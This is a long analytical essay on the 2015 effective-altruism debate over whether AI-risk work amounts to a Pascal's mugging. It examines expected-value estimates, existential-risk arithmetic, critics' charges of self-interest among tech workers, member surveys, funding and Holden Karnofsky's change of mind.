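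Alexander's better argument, near the end, is about asteroids. Astronomers know fairly well how often giant asteroids hit the Earth, and the yearly chance is far greater than 10⁻⁶⁶. Everything Bostrom says about future lives applies to asteroids as much as to AI, so even a reader who shares all of Matthews's doubts about AI still faces the argument for reducing existential risk. Alexander thought effective altruists had signed up to at least consider trusting the mathematics when it gives a weird answer, as it does here. But he gave less than a third of his own donations to charities working on existential risk. He admitted that he couldn't justify giving so little and called it a "sanity-preserving exception".

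### Voting, and an estimate without future people

Alexander, Carey and MIRI all said that people who worked on AI risk did not rely on tiny probabilities. To support that claim, someone had to estimate the probabilities.

Three years before the Vox report, Robert Wiblin (2012) compared existential risk with politics in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, and Carey quoted him at length in August 2015. Wiblin put the chance that one volunteer in a US presidential campaign swings the result at somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Some people think campaigning is a waste of time because the candidates are too similar or the chance is too low, but he had never heard anyone reject it on principle for combining a low probability with a large benefit.

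A simple rule of ignoring tiny probabilities is hard to reconcile with voting. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* mentions an estimate that the chance of casting the deciding vote is k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the race is. In an election with 20 million voters, the chance is at most one in 2 million, so somebody who ignores probabilities below one in a million would never vote in it for the sake of the result. If everyone followed the rule, there would be no result, even though the voters together are certain to decide it. The same problem arises with petitions and protests.

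A good deal of research works the same way, and this seems to be the real difference from the wizard. Giving him a thousand wallets would make his spell no more likely to work, but adding a thousand competent people to a campaign or a laboratory normally raises the chance of success, perhaps by a lot. Each person's share of that increase is small because many people contribute to it.

The comparison still doesn't establish how likely AI safety research is to avert a catastrophe. Campaigners can look at past elections, and they know that a vote for their candidate helps, but in 2015 nobody had seen an AI catastrophe narrowly averted or knew which research would avert one.

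Wiblin tried to supply a number on 15 December 2015. Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, set out what a person working on AI might believe:

1. There is a 10 per cent chance that people create a superintelligence within 100 years.
2. There is a 30 per cent chance that the problem of making it safe can be solved by working on it harder and earlier.
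3. Five suitable researchers, starting now and continuing for their whole careers, would achieve 1 per cent of that improvement, or 0.3 percentage points.
4. Together they have a 0.1 × 0.003 = 0.0003 chance of making such an AI much better aligned with human values. That is 0.03 per cent, or 0.006 percentage points each.

So each researcher has a chance of about 1 in 17,000, which is higher than any volunteer's in Wiblin's election. The list does not include future generations. He also did not say how many lives were at stake, but about 7.3 billion people were alive in 2015. If a badly aligned superintelligence would kill all of them and a well aligned one would kill none, one researcher's career would save 7.3 billion × 0.00006, or roughly 440,000 lives in expectation, compared with about 580 for MacAskill's banker, who gives to bed nets.

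That leaves a margin for error of about 750 to 1. A career in AI safety beats the banker's if it has more than about a one-in-12.6-million chance of saving everyone now alive. That probability is just below the bottom of Wiblin's range for campaign volunteers. Someone who thinks the chance is about that high doesn't need to rely on Bostrom's 10⁵² lives or settle what we owe to people who don't exist yet.

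The margin shrinks quickly, however, when we add what Wiblin's list leaves out. The superintelligence might not arrive for decades, by which time many people who were alive in 2015 will have died and the rest will be old. Suppose 3 billion of them are still alive when it arrives, with an average of 20 years left to live. A bed net gives the child it saves 60 more years, so by that measure their deaths would equal the loss of 1 billion full lives, and the researcher now saves 60,000. The list also omits how bad a failure would be. If a badly aligned superintelligence has only a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and otherwise kills no one, the figure falls to 6,000. These numbers are invented too, but they aren't especially unfavorable to the researcher, and they cut the lead over the banker from 750 times to about ten.

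The result then depends almost entirely on the third step, the estimate that five more people would achieve 1 per cent of the possible improvement. Wiblin defended it with a quick check. Five people would have increased the effort at the time by 20 per cent, which implies that about 25 people were working on the problem, and 1 per cent of the possible improvement sounds modest for a fifth more work. But if progress were proportional to the number of researchers, 500 would achieve all of it, and nobody knew in 2015 whether 500 careers would be enough. If five people achieve 0.05 per cent of the improvement instead, the estimate falls from 6,000 lives to 300, fewer than the banker would save.

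There is also a more general reason to mark such estimates down. According to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, whichever option looks best to you probably looks better than it is, and the more speculative it is, the more it will fall short. A small example shows how severe this can be. Suppose that charities typically do 1 unit of good per dollar, give or take 1. A rough calculation credits a new charity with 1,000 units, but it could easily be wrong by 1,000. If both the charities and the errors follow bell curves, the best estimate is an average in which each figure counts in inverse proportion to the square of its spread:

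(1 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.000001) ÷ (1 + 0.000001) ≈ 1.001

The calculation changes your estimate by only a tenth of one per cent. Wiblin had accepted in 2012 that some correction of this kind was needed. The size of the correction depends on your starting assumptions. Assuming a bell curve with a spread of 1 practically rules out a charity a hundred times better than normal, yet effective altruism began with the discovery that differences of that size exist. Still, anyone who multiplies four guesses together and gets 440,000 lives should expect the true figure to be lower.

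These objections don't make Wiblin's estimate a Pascal's mugging, and he would probably have welcomed most of them. He called it "completely reasonable" to think his numbers far too optimistic, and said there were strong arguments for waiting and working on the problem later. He wanted critics to make those arguments instead of invoking Pascal's mugging to avoid them. That was a fair request, but unfortunately he made it four months after the Vox report, when most of its readers had presumably moved on.

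### Did anyone really argue from tiny probabilities?

Commenters below Wiblin's post thought he was not critical enough of his own side. One said that "Pascal's mugging" was the only possible response to Bostrom's style of argument, which was most of what he heard in favour of work on existential risk. Another quoted the recent New Yorker profile, according to which Bostrom held that "even the tiniest step" towards reducing the chance of extinction was nearly infinitely valuable. This commenter wrote that people would keep objecting to Pascal's mugging while the best-known academic on that side argued this way. A third had heard Yudkowsky disown the argument in talks.

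Wiblin replied that Bostrom surely thought a collective effort on AI safety had a better than 1 per cent chance of success. He saw the tiny-probability argument as a fallback to use with people who were sure the work would fail. He understood the temptation to use it but thought advocates should instead argue that the problem could probably be solved. He added that he wasn't sure one should always refuse a Pascal's mugging.

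The critics were right that people had made this argument. Bostrom had published the calculation, and Matthews was not the only person who heard it at the conference. But Matthews treated a fallback argument as the main one, and refuting the fallback doesn't show whether the main argument is any good.

Advocates are also to blame for some of the confusion, because when asked for evidence that a research programme works, they can always reply that even a tiny chance of success is enough. Bostrom's calculation gives the same result for a brilliant programme and a hopeless one, so it can't help a donor choose between MIRI and any other organisation.

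### Making a difference, in the right direction

The charge of Pascal's mugging concerns the probability that a donation would prevent an AI catastrophe, so the common retort that such a catastrophe isn't improbable doesn't answer it. Suppose there is an even chance of a nuclear war next year, and a stranger offers to prevent it by standing on one leg if you give him $10. The offer is still a mugging, because your $10 would almost certainly make no difference to whether war occurs.

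High odds of disaster can even count against working on the problem. Wiblin ended his post with four possibilities. The safety problem might turn out to be a misunderstanding, or it might be fairly easy to solve in the time available. It might be a close call, with the outcome depending on how hard people work and when they start. Or it might be almost impossible, and "we are therefore probably screwed". More work only does much good if it's a close call, so a person who is 99 per cent sure of catastrophe because the problem is nearly insoluble has less reason to become a researcher than someone who thinks it could go either way. Wiblin answered that too little work had been done to tell which of the four was true, and that this was no reason to rule out a close call.

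It is harder to tell whether a researcher's work makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Carey had listed kinds of work that seemed unlikely to bring one closer, but he couldn't rule it out. Suppose a researcher has a 6 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 5 in 100,000 chance of causing one, perhaps because the work makes AI more useful and companies build it faster. The net benefit is then 1 in 100,000, a sixth of Wiblin's figure. If the chance of causing a catastrophe were 7 in 100,000, the work would increase the risk overall.

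This suggests a stronger version of what Matthews wrote about precision. It matters a great deal that nobody can distinguish a 10⁻¹⁷ cut in risk from an *increase* of the same size. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the cut saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation and the increase loses as many, so if each has a probability of one half, they cancel out, however large the stakes. Failing to distinguish a cut of 10⁻¹⁷ from one of 10⁻⁶⁵ matters much less, because the average of the two would still save an enormous number of lives.

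Readers of *Pascal's Mugging* raised a similar objection to the original puzzle. One asked why refusing the five dollars should make the killings more likely rather than less, when typing a random string of letters might just as well cause a disaster in some other universe. Another person answered that the mugger had said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky had already seen that unless the probabilities on the two sides cancel exactly, any remaining difference, however small, will determine the decision. No evidence could show which side is more probable at 10⁻²⁰, but some might at 6 in 100,000, such as whether AI companies use the safety research or only read it for ideas on building better products. Even then, Kaufman's worry about feedback applies.

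### How long will the future be?

Thorstad criticises an earlier step in the argument, the estimated number of future lives. His paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* argues that estimates like Bostrom's leave out things that would make them much smaller. A sympathetic opponent, the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, summarised and answered the paper in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (7 December 2025).

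One of the mistakes concerns cumulative risk. A future of a billion years contains a million periods of a thousand years, and humanity has to survive all of them. If the risk of extinction in each is only 0.001 per cent, the chance of surviving them all is 0.99999 to the power of a million, or about 0.0045 per cent. Another is to ignore background risk, the risk from everything else that could kill us if AI doesn't. Anyone who thinks this century is dangerous enough to justify donations should probably expect later ones to be dangerous too. The third concerns population. Demographers generally expect the number of people to decline as countries get richer, so it's odd to assume that our descendants will fill the galaxy with as many people as it can hold.

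Background risk lowers the value of preventing extinction this century by far more than it may seem to. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century, for ever, the expected number of centuries it survives is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …, or 4. Removing this century's risk completely raises the sum to 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …, or 5. The gain is one century on average, or about 10 billion lives if that many people live in each century, because the later centuries are as dangerous as before.

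In this model, cutting this century's risk by some amount gains five times that amount in centuries. Bostrom's cut of 10⁻²⁰ therefore saves 10⁻²⁰ × 5 × 10¹⁰ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a life, compared with 10³⁰ lives under Bostrom's inputs. If we treat the 0.006 percentage points as a cut in the risk of extinction, Wiblin's researcher saves 0.00006 × 5 × 10¹⁰ = 3 million lives. So the argument from tiny probabilities fails in this model, but the argument from ordinary ones still gives a substantial benefit.

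Bentham's Bulldog would say that the model works only because it assumes the risk is permanent. Very advanced AI might bring the risk of extinction close to zero for billions of years. He supposed that there is a 10 per cent chance that such a safe state is possible, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else kills us before we reach it. Together these cut the value of preventing a catastrophe by a factor of 100. A 1 per cent chance that people will try to create as many happy lives as they can would cut it by another factor of 100. Next to 10⁵², he wrote, two orders of magnitude "are nothing". To win the argument, Thorstad would have to show that the optimistic future is almost impossible, not just unlikely. Bentham's Bulldog also thought that 10⁵² was far too low, since there is some chance of discovering a way to create infinitely many happy minds, and any such chance makes the expected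 number infinite.

The arithmetic is sound, and the same move defeated Matthews's point about 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻⁶⁵. Averaging over several models gives nearly all the weight to the most extravagant one. Bentham's Bulldog openly assumed what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a big enough gain can outweigh any ordinary good. He thought Thorstad had granted this for the sake of argument. A reader who does not grant it has little reason to be moved, since the same reasoning leads Pascal to hand over his wallet in the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging.

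The commenters were not convinced either. One, who writes as Arepo, pointed out that if one action has infinite expected value then so does every other, because an infinite future is possible whatever you do. He also said that in real life the expected payoff often falls as the promised reward grows, and saw no reason for this to stop when rewards become astronomical. Bostrom's Pascal had reasoned the same way when the mugger offered him 20,000 livres. Another commenter, mhendric, said the original argument was that dangerous technology threatened a vast number of future people, so we should reduce the danger. Now the argument also required a technology that could remove all other dangers, and descendants who would choose to have enormous numbers of children. He expected many people, including funders, to find this version less attractive, and complained that hardly any serious calculation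 for a real project took account of these complications.

MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, has also turned against the conclusion Bostrom drew from his calculation, that reducing existential risk should be the overwhelming priority for anyone who cares about the long-term future. In *Against Maxipok*, he and Assadi object that this treats nearly every possible future as either close to worthless or close to the best. If many futures fall in between, the values and institutions that a surviving humanity ends up with could also matter enormously, and people may be able to influence those in the coming century. MacAskill accepts that the far future is what counts, and the objection doesn't depend on disputing Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² lives.

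## Does it matter that many who worried about AI worked in technology?

Matthews and Srinivasan thought the case for AI work was weak, and suggested that people believed it because it made them important.

In Vox, Matthews put the caveat "At the risk of overgeneralizing" before his remark that computer science majors had "convinced each other" of their own subject's importance. Boing Boing dropped the caveat and wrote of "computer scientists believing that computer science has all the answers". Matthews also thought the movement was increasingly obsessed with ideas that "reflect the class position and interests of the movement's members". Later in the article he blamed its narrow membership for "very real intellectual blinders". That is a different accusation from self-interest, because people with blinders may have no stake in a conclusion and simply never meet anyone who would point out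 what they have missed.

Srinivasan was more interested in the donors. She named PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, Skype developer Jaan Tallinn and Musk as major supporters of research on existential risk, and asked, "Who doesn't want to believe that their work is of overwhelming humanitarian significance?" Her examples are slightly odd, since nobody argues that online payments or internet calls will save humanity. But if the argument about AI risk is right, computing is the most important industry in history, and some people may enjoy belonging to it even if it is important because it could end the world.

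She also worried that people could use effective altruism's calculations to hear "exactly what we want to hear". Wiblin's estimate of what a safety researcher achieves shows how this might happen. It depended largely on one guess that nobody in 2015 could check, so people could easily arrive at the answer they hoped for.

### Wiblin's reply

In *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, published on 15 December, Wiblin (2015) gave three reasons to think Matthews had the history wrong. He then argued that the charge would prove nothing even if it were true.

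Wiblin's first reason was that the early believers were more often mathematicians, philosophers or people who worked across several fields. He was studying genetics and economics when he started to worry, and he remembered computer scientists as relatively resistant to the idea. Carey had told similar stories in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*. Yudkowsky had wanted to build AI and had to switch to making it safe. Bostrom began as a philosopher, and avoided science fiction so that it wouldn't bias him. Russell was already a professor of AI when, on sabbatical, he decided that Yudkowsky had a point. Carey complained that people who worried about AI "can't win", because critics call them uninformed if they aren't computer scientists and self-serving if they are.

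A commenter below Wiblin's post suggested that Matthews should have written "math" or "math and philosophy" instead of computer science. That is more accurate, but it doesn't help Wiblin much. MIRI hoped to make AI safe by proving theorems, and a mathematician who thinks mathematics will save the world is open to the same suspicion as a programmer who thinks programming will. Yudkowsky's story can be read either way. He abandoned the project he had wanted to work on, which is a lot to give up for a comforting belief, but he thought his subject was the most important in the world both before and after.

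The answer also depends on what counts as "early". People had discussed AI risk for years on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. In the forum's *2014 Survey Results*, 31.7 per cent of respondents worked in practical computing and another 9.9 per cent in AI or other academic computing, compared with 8.1 per cent in mathematics and 2.4 per cent in philosophy, or about four people in computing for every mathematician or philosopher. Most respondents were not among the first to worry about AI, and many may not have worried about it at all, so Wiblin could still be right about the founders. But the conference Matthews attended was in 2015, and by then many programmers were involved.

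Wiblin's second reason was that believing in AI risk is more likely to make you despair than feel like a hero. In the early days nobody could see a clear path to a solution, and most of those who worried, including Wiblin, thought they were unqualified to look for one. Many became anxious and despondent. He thought the belief had spread anyway because the arguments were so hard to rebut.

This is not a good answer to Srinivasan, because she had written about significance, and a belief can make people feel significant even if it frightens them. Wiblin came close to conceding this later in the post, when he mentioned that people throughout history have believed, usually wrongly, that they were living at a crucial time. Despair also describes the early days better than the summer of 2015, when Musk was already paying for research and a newcomer to the conference at Google could become convinced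 and find a possible career in the field in one weekend.

His third reason was that almost everyone he knew who was especially worried about AI had first expected to use their skills well on another cause, such as poverty or factory farming, so they didn't need AI in order to feel useful. *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, an insider's forum post about Srinivasan's article, says that everyone around the Centre for Effective Altruism and GiveWell had started with global poverty (and, at GiveWell, American education), and that hardly any of them had a background in computer science or technology. It says they came to support AI safety research after engaging with the arguments "over a period of years". An attendee commenting under Carey's reply added that many people had moved into computer science because they were worried about AI. Professional interest can't explain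 those people's worry, because they were worried before they entered the field.

I expect this reason would persuade more sceptics than the other two if someone had checked it, because whether people changed their jobs or their minds first is a matter of fact. But it rests on what two insiders said about people they knew, and it doesn't cover the donors Srinivasan named or most of the crowd at Google. It is also compatible with part of what Matthews wrote, since colleagues who discuss an argument for years have many chances to convince each other, although they may do so because the argument is good.

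Another commenter relayed the point that the money in computing was in companies rather than AI safety research, so programmers who wanted profit and glory would do better to believe in earning to give. The commenter admitted that this "opens up a different line of possible criticism", presumably that earning to give is a convenient belief for someone who already has a well-paid job. A self-interested motive could probably be found for almost any conclusion.

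### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Finally, Wiblin argued that hardly anyone would find worries about AI more convincing if they came from chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors while computer scientists were unconcerned, even though the worriers would then have no professional stake in the matter. Many people had given computer scientists' lack of concern as a reason not to worry. Someone who dismisses the experts as self-serving and everyone else as ignorant has a view that is "unresponsive to anyone else's judgement", which Wiblin called "a very bad place to be".

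How much a group's opinion should move you depends on how likely its members would be to hold it if it were false. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger from AI is serious, and then you learn that some experts are worried. The figures below are invented:

| Experts | Chance they worry if the danger is real | Chance they worry if it isn't | Your new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
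| No stake in the answer | 60% | 15% | 31% |
| The belief flatters them | 80% | 70% | 11% |
| The belief is awkward for them | 20% | 2% | 53% |

In the first row the experts are four times as likely to worry if the danger is real, so your odds go from 1 to 9 up to 4 to 9, which is 31 per cent. In the second row you learn almost nothing from their worry, because they would probably worry whether or not the danger is real. Your estimate still doesn't fall below the 10 per cent you started with, because it could fall only if these experts were more likely to worry about a false danger than a real one.

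So if Matthews was right about the computer scientists, people had a reason to stop taking their word for it, but they could still be right. A commenter on Wiblin's post made much the same point by quoting a well-known example. If a senator writes that senators should earn more, it may be relevant that he is a senator, but a critic who thinks the argument is bad should say what is wrong with it. The senator's job matters more when he asks us to trust him on something we can't check. Most readers of Vox, and probably most people at the conference, had no way to judge how soon superintelligence might arrive, so they had some reason to care who was telling them.

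The last row of the table shows a way out of Wiblin's dilemma. A sceptic can reject the opinion of experts who have something to gain and still listen to those who would prefer the danger not to exist. The commenter who brought up the senator thought that publicity about AI risk worked against the interests of many people in the technology industry. Russell, for example, had no obvious reason to want his own field to look dangerous, so Matthews's explanation fits him badly.

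Wiblin also compared AI with nuclear weapons, and guessed that the first people to warn about them were close to the relevant physics. Physicists did give the serious early warnings, and their profession was no reason to ignore them. But by early 1939 laboratories in several countries had repeated the experiment that split the uranium atom, so other scientists didn't have to rely on anyone's good character. Researchers who worried about superintelligence in 2015 had nothing comparable to show. That lack of feedback, which also bothered Kaufman, gave people more reason to scrutinize the researchers' motives.

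The phrase "convinced each other" raises a problem separate from self-interest, which is that the opinions may not be independent. If two experts from the first row reach the same view independently, your estimate rises to 64 per cent, but it stays at 31 if the second merely believed the first. A hundred people who have read *Superintelligence* and discussed it mainly with one another may therefore add little to Nick Bostrom's own opinion.

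All of this applies to the critics too. Srinivasan relied on Matthews for her account of the conference, and Boing Boing relied on Vox, so the three articles depend on one eyewitness. AI researchers who dismissed the danger had careers to protect. The attendee who commented under Carey's reply thought people who worked on poverty or animals were just as "self-serving", since many of them had also started out in the cause they promoted. Someone who hands out bed nets presumably wants her work to have overwhelming humanitarian significance, and a philosopher who writes about politics may want the same. Bed nets differ in that a trial can show that the person handing them out is wrong about their value.

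Matthews liked the movement and had praised it in print, so his criticism deserves more weight than an opponent's would. The commenter who mentioned the senator guessed that Matthews hadn't read *Superintelligence* and told him to do so. A couple of weeks later, somebody replied with a link to Matthews's 2014 interview with Bostrom about the book.

The forum post on Srinivasan's article was more even-handed. It rejected the idea that effective altruists were "rationalising" about AI but accepted that they were probably biased towards keeping the political status quo. Wiblin didn't think it helped to accuse opponents of possible biases without some evidence of how large each one was.

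### Was the bias in the solution?

One commenter offered Wiblin a more charitable reading of Matthews, in which computer scientists may have been right to see AI as a problem but were biased in thinking the answer was more computer science, "rather than, e.g., to do political lobbying" or to change society's approach to AI. The commenter then replied to this argument that people had done other kinds of work, that it is often sensible to stick to what you know, and that computer science may be more useful on AI than on problems that are mainly political.

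This version of the charge seems to me the hardest to dismiss. It could be true even if nobody was deluded about the danger, and it would explain why somebody had to ask, before the panel at Google, why there was so little talk of regulating or stopping AI development. The reply that people should stick to what they know works for each person but not for the movement. A programmer may rightly think she would make a poor lobbyist, but if nearly all the members are programmers and each makes the same sensible choice, nobody does the lobbying. So it matters who belonged to the movement, even if every member reasoned perfectly.

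### Who the members were

Matthews described the movement as "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers". There was good evidence when he wrote that it was very male. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues analysed answers from 813 people who said they could be described as effective altruists. Of those who gave their gender, 75.0 per cent were men. The share was 84.5 per cent among people who reached the survey through LessWrong and 70.1 per cent among those the organisers had contacted personally.

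That difference matters because nobody had a list of effective altruists from which to draw a random sample. The organisers shared the survey on LessWrong, in Facebook groups and on mailing lists, but failed to get GiveWell or the Centre for Effective Altruism to distribute it, so LessWrong readers were probably overrepresented. As a check, they messaged 200 randomly chosen members of the main Facebook group, offering a chance to win $250. Only 28 took part, of whom two thirds were men. A separate 2013 survey of 42 people in the organisers' own network had also found that 75 per cent were men.

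*The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* opened that November, three months after the conference, and found 2,352 effective altruists, about 74 per cent of them men. Its organisers launched it on the movement's Facebook page and at first told people not to share it, which gave them a group to compare later respondents with. Garrett Broad, a speaker at a symposium on animal advocacy, criticised the survey for not asking about race.

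Nobody could check "very white" against a survey until Gertsch and Barnett (2017) reported in *EA Survey 2017 Series* that 88.9 per cent of the 1,069 people who answered the question were white. The report lists another 621 as preferring not to answer, but one of the survey's organisers explained in the comments that 554 people had taken a shorter survey about donations, which left the question out.

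The same survey is the best guide to what members had studied. Computer science came first with 18.9 per cent, followed by mathematics with 16.1 and philosophy with 9.9, so the commenter who proposed "math and philosophy" was right to name both, but computer science belonged on the list too. People could choose more than one subject, yet the percentages add up to only about 95, which suggests they are shares of answers rather than of people. Technical and mathematical subjects, including engineering and physics, make up nearly half of the total. Computer science and mathematics were also the two most common choices among the 1,916 people who answered this question in *EA Survey 2019 Series*.

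The description "dominated by tech industry workers" is harder to support. In a questionnaire that 80,000 Hours ran before the conference, 9 per cent of respondents planned to go into software engineering, 9 per cent into finance and 16 per cent into academia. None of these figures describes the people at Google, where Matthews got his impression. The later figures may not describe the movement of 2015 well either, because it was growing fast. A commenter on that year's survey noted that 37 per cent of respondents had first got involved that year.

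A proper test of Matthews's explanation would compare worry about AI among people who had studied different subjects. Gertsch and Barnett compared it by age and by politics, but not by subject. They found that members younger than the median were keener on AI than older ones, by 53.1 per cent to 37.9. Hurford and colleagues came a little closer, finding that 45.5 per cent of those who arrived from LessWrong supported existential risk as a cause, compared with 40.0 per cent of those from Facebook and 33.9 per cent of the organisers' contacts. Matthews would have expected a gap in that direction, but LessWrong's readers had also seen more of the arguments, which could also explain it.

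In the December 2024 survey, which again relied on volunteers, 68.8 per cent of respondents were men and 75.0 per cent were white. In the comments on *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, the public call for respondents, the organiser of a local group asked about the deadline to plan how to get members to complete the survey. *EA Survey 2024* warns that such efforts may distort the figures for particular cities.

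Matthews feared that the focus on AI would make it harder to attract people unlike the existing members. The men's share has fallen by about six percentage points since 2014, and the white share by about fourteen since 2017, while AI has taken up more of the movement's attention. The women's share rose only from 23.5 to 26.3 per cent, and a rise in people who gave another gender offset more than half of the fall in the men's share. These surveys can't show whether the movement would have changed faster without AI.

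## Was the movement turning from global poverty to AI?

Matthews wrote that effective altruism had begun as "mostly about fighting global poverty" and was "becoming more and more about" paying computer scientists to prevent an AI apocalypse. The Centre for Effective Altruism replied that people who focused on AI were a minority. Both statements can be true. If the share of members working on AI rose from 5% to 10% in a year, the movement would be turning towards AI even though 90% of members worked on something else. The answer also depends on whose priorities we count, because the members, the people running the organisations and the biggest donors did not all want the same thing.

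### The "big tent" reply

Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague wrote the Centre's reply with help from several others, but spoke only for themselves. They called Matthews's article well worth reading but denied that the movement had lost sight of its mission. They said that mission had always included working out which problems do the most harm and which ones people can do the most about. They were not surprised that people had answered these hard questions differently. Many members still prioritised poverty, and four organisations, including GiveWell and Giving What We Can, worked broadly on the developing world.

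They admitted that concern about superintelligent machines was speculative. But they argued that AI was advancing fast and governments change more slowly than technology, so it made sense for a few people to start work before the problem became urgent. They wrote that some effective altruists thought the right number of people working on it was "quite a bit above zero".

A commenter told them they could safely use a stronger word than "some", because plenty of effective altruists would not give their own next donation to an AI charity but would want AI safety to get some of the money if they were dividing up all the funding in the world. The commenter thought the movement's talk of finding the single best cause hid this. Someone else agreed that a multi-billion-dollar industry ought to have at least a few people thinking about what happens if it succeeds.

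Hutchinson and her colleague were much firmer about the attendees who had called global poverty a "rounding error", writing that "dismissing the suffering of those living in poverty is not defensible". They added that even someone who cares mostly about the long term has a reason to fight poverty, because reducing hunger and disease makes people better educated and more productive, which reduces conflict and permanently raises living standards.

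This second argument doesn't answer what Matthews had heard. The attendees were comparing poverty with 10⁵² future lives, and next to that number a permanent rise in living standards on one planet is a rounding error too. The rise also lasts only as long as humanity does. To avoid the attendees' conclusion, you have to reject some step in their reasoning, such as letting tiny probabilities of enormous gains decide everything. The statement rejected the conclusion without disputing any of the steps. In April 2026 34th Street (2026), a student magazine, was still using the phrase "rounding error" to explain longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very long-term future.

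The two authors more readily accepted Matthews's other complaints. They said the movement had members around the world and across the political spectrum but could be more diverse. They added that the Centre employed someone full-time to make it more inclusive. They wrote "we should fix that" about self-congratulation, but defended spending some time on what had gone well.

One commenter under Carey's reply to Matthews was more pessimistic, writing that poverty was "increasingly marginalised and dismissed" and that people failed to notice because it stayed at the front of the movement's publicity. The commenter said this publicity was often a way to recruit people and later direct them towards existential risk or meta-charity. The commenter declined to identify anyone who did this, had not been at the conference and leaned towards poverty charities, so the testimony is fairly weak on its own.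 The comment also quoted another member's complaint that people committed to poverty often seemed to count as "incomplete or fledgling EAs". That complaint concerns status and could be true even if most members favoured poverty as a cause.

### What members supported

Hurford and colleagues opened their survey in May 2014, more than a year before the conference. *What Cause(s) Do You Support?* (Gaensbauer 2015) lists how many people supported each cause. Respondents could choose as many causes as they liked. The percentages here are shares of the 813 effective altruists in the survey.

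| Cause | Supporters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 579 | 71% |
| Meta-charity | 422 | 52% |
| Rationality | 411 | 51% |
| Research on which causes to prioritise | 345 | 42% |
| AI risk | 332 | 41% |
| Environmentalism | 317 | 39% |
| Existential risk | 301 | 37% |
| Animals | 296 | 36% |
| Politics | 291 | 36% |
| Far future | 233 | 29% |

When the survey team treated AI, existential risk and the far future as a single group, the group had 441 supporters, or 54 per cent of respondents. Adding the separate rows for AI and existential risk gives 633, or 78 per cent, which would put them ahead of poverty, but this counts many people twice because they chose both. At least one account of the survey seems to have added the rows this way. Supporters of AI work were a minority in 2014, as the Centre said, but a large one.

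Far fewer people put AI first. In *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, which opened three months after the conference, 37 per cent named poverty as the top priority. Research on which causes to prioritise came second with 9.4 per cent, so AI must have had less. If the survey again listed AI, existential risk and the far future separately, their combined share could have been higher. Together, the two surveys fit what the commenter had told Hutchinson and her colleague, that many people wanted somebody to work on AI but few thought it should come before everything else.

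Donations followed the same pattern. The three organisations that the most respondents gave to all help the very poor: the Against Malaria Foundation, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worms, and GiveDirectly. Respondents gave $6.8 million in total in 2014, but the median was only $330, so a few large donors gave most of the money, and they may have favoured different organisations.

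These respondents were also volunteers, and a fifth of them had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, which might have inflated support for AI. Chris Cundy, who wrote the report on *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, did not detect a significant difference in preferred cause between people who reached the survey by different routes, but a convenience sample is poorly suited to detecting one.

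The survey has a little indirect evidence on whether people felt looked down on. Of those who answered, 64 per cent called the movement welcoming and 9 per cent unwelcoming. But 37 per cent said that worry about not being "EA enough" sometimes kept them from taking part or taking action. That worry may have had nothing to do with poverty, since someone who cared about AI and had an ordinary job could have felt it just as easily.

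### The money in 2015

Very little money went to AI safety at the time. In its August 2015 overview, GiveWell put the budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million a year each. Elon Musk's $10 million for the Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers equaled five years of both budgets. Respondents to the 2015 survey had given more than three times the two annual budgets combined in a single year.

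The AI risk field is so small that it can grow several times over without taking much money from poverty charities. Musk's gift probably cost them nothing, since there is no particular reason to think he would otherwise have spent it on bed nets. Effective altruists in particular should ask where new money for one cause would otherwise have gone before they call it a loss to another.

Money that the Open Philanthropy Project spent on AI, however, could have gone to the poor, because its funders, Moskovitz and Tuna, also supported GiveWell's charities.

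### Holden Karnofsky's change of mind

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and later led the Open Philanthropy Project. His 2016 piece for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, describes how he went from doubting MIRI to funding work on AI risk.

He first heard the argument in 2007, found it fascinating, and accepted that a powerful AI would not necessarily share human values. But almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI, and he assumed that the experts had strong objections that he didn't know about. MIRI's staff also seemed unrealistic to him, because they thought they might build human-level AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. Most of the supporters he met argued that the goal was so important that "even an infinitesimal chance of success" would make MIRI the best charity. Matthews heard much the same argument at Google in 2015.

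By 2012 Karnofsky thought he had found the missing objection, which was that MIRI assumed advanced AI would be an agent when it might remain a tool. He published this with his other criticisms and guessed that the experts had something similar in mind.

Karnofsky then moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues mostly had no worked-out reason to dismiss the danger. They weren't interested, or were afraid of looking unserious. When he skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014, he thought it made MIRI's case more clearly, but expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. The book won a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 convinced him that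 there were no strong hidden objections.

He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. This method seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, which undercut the objection he had published in 2012.

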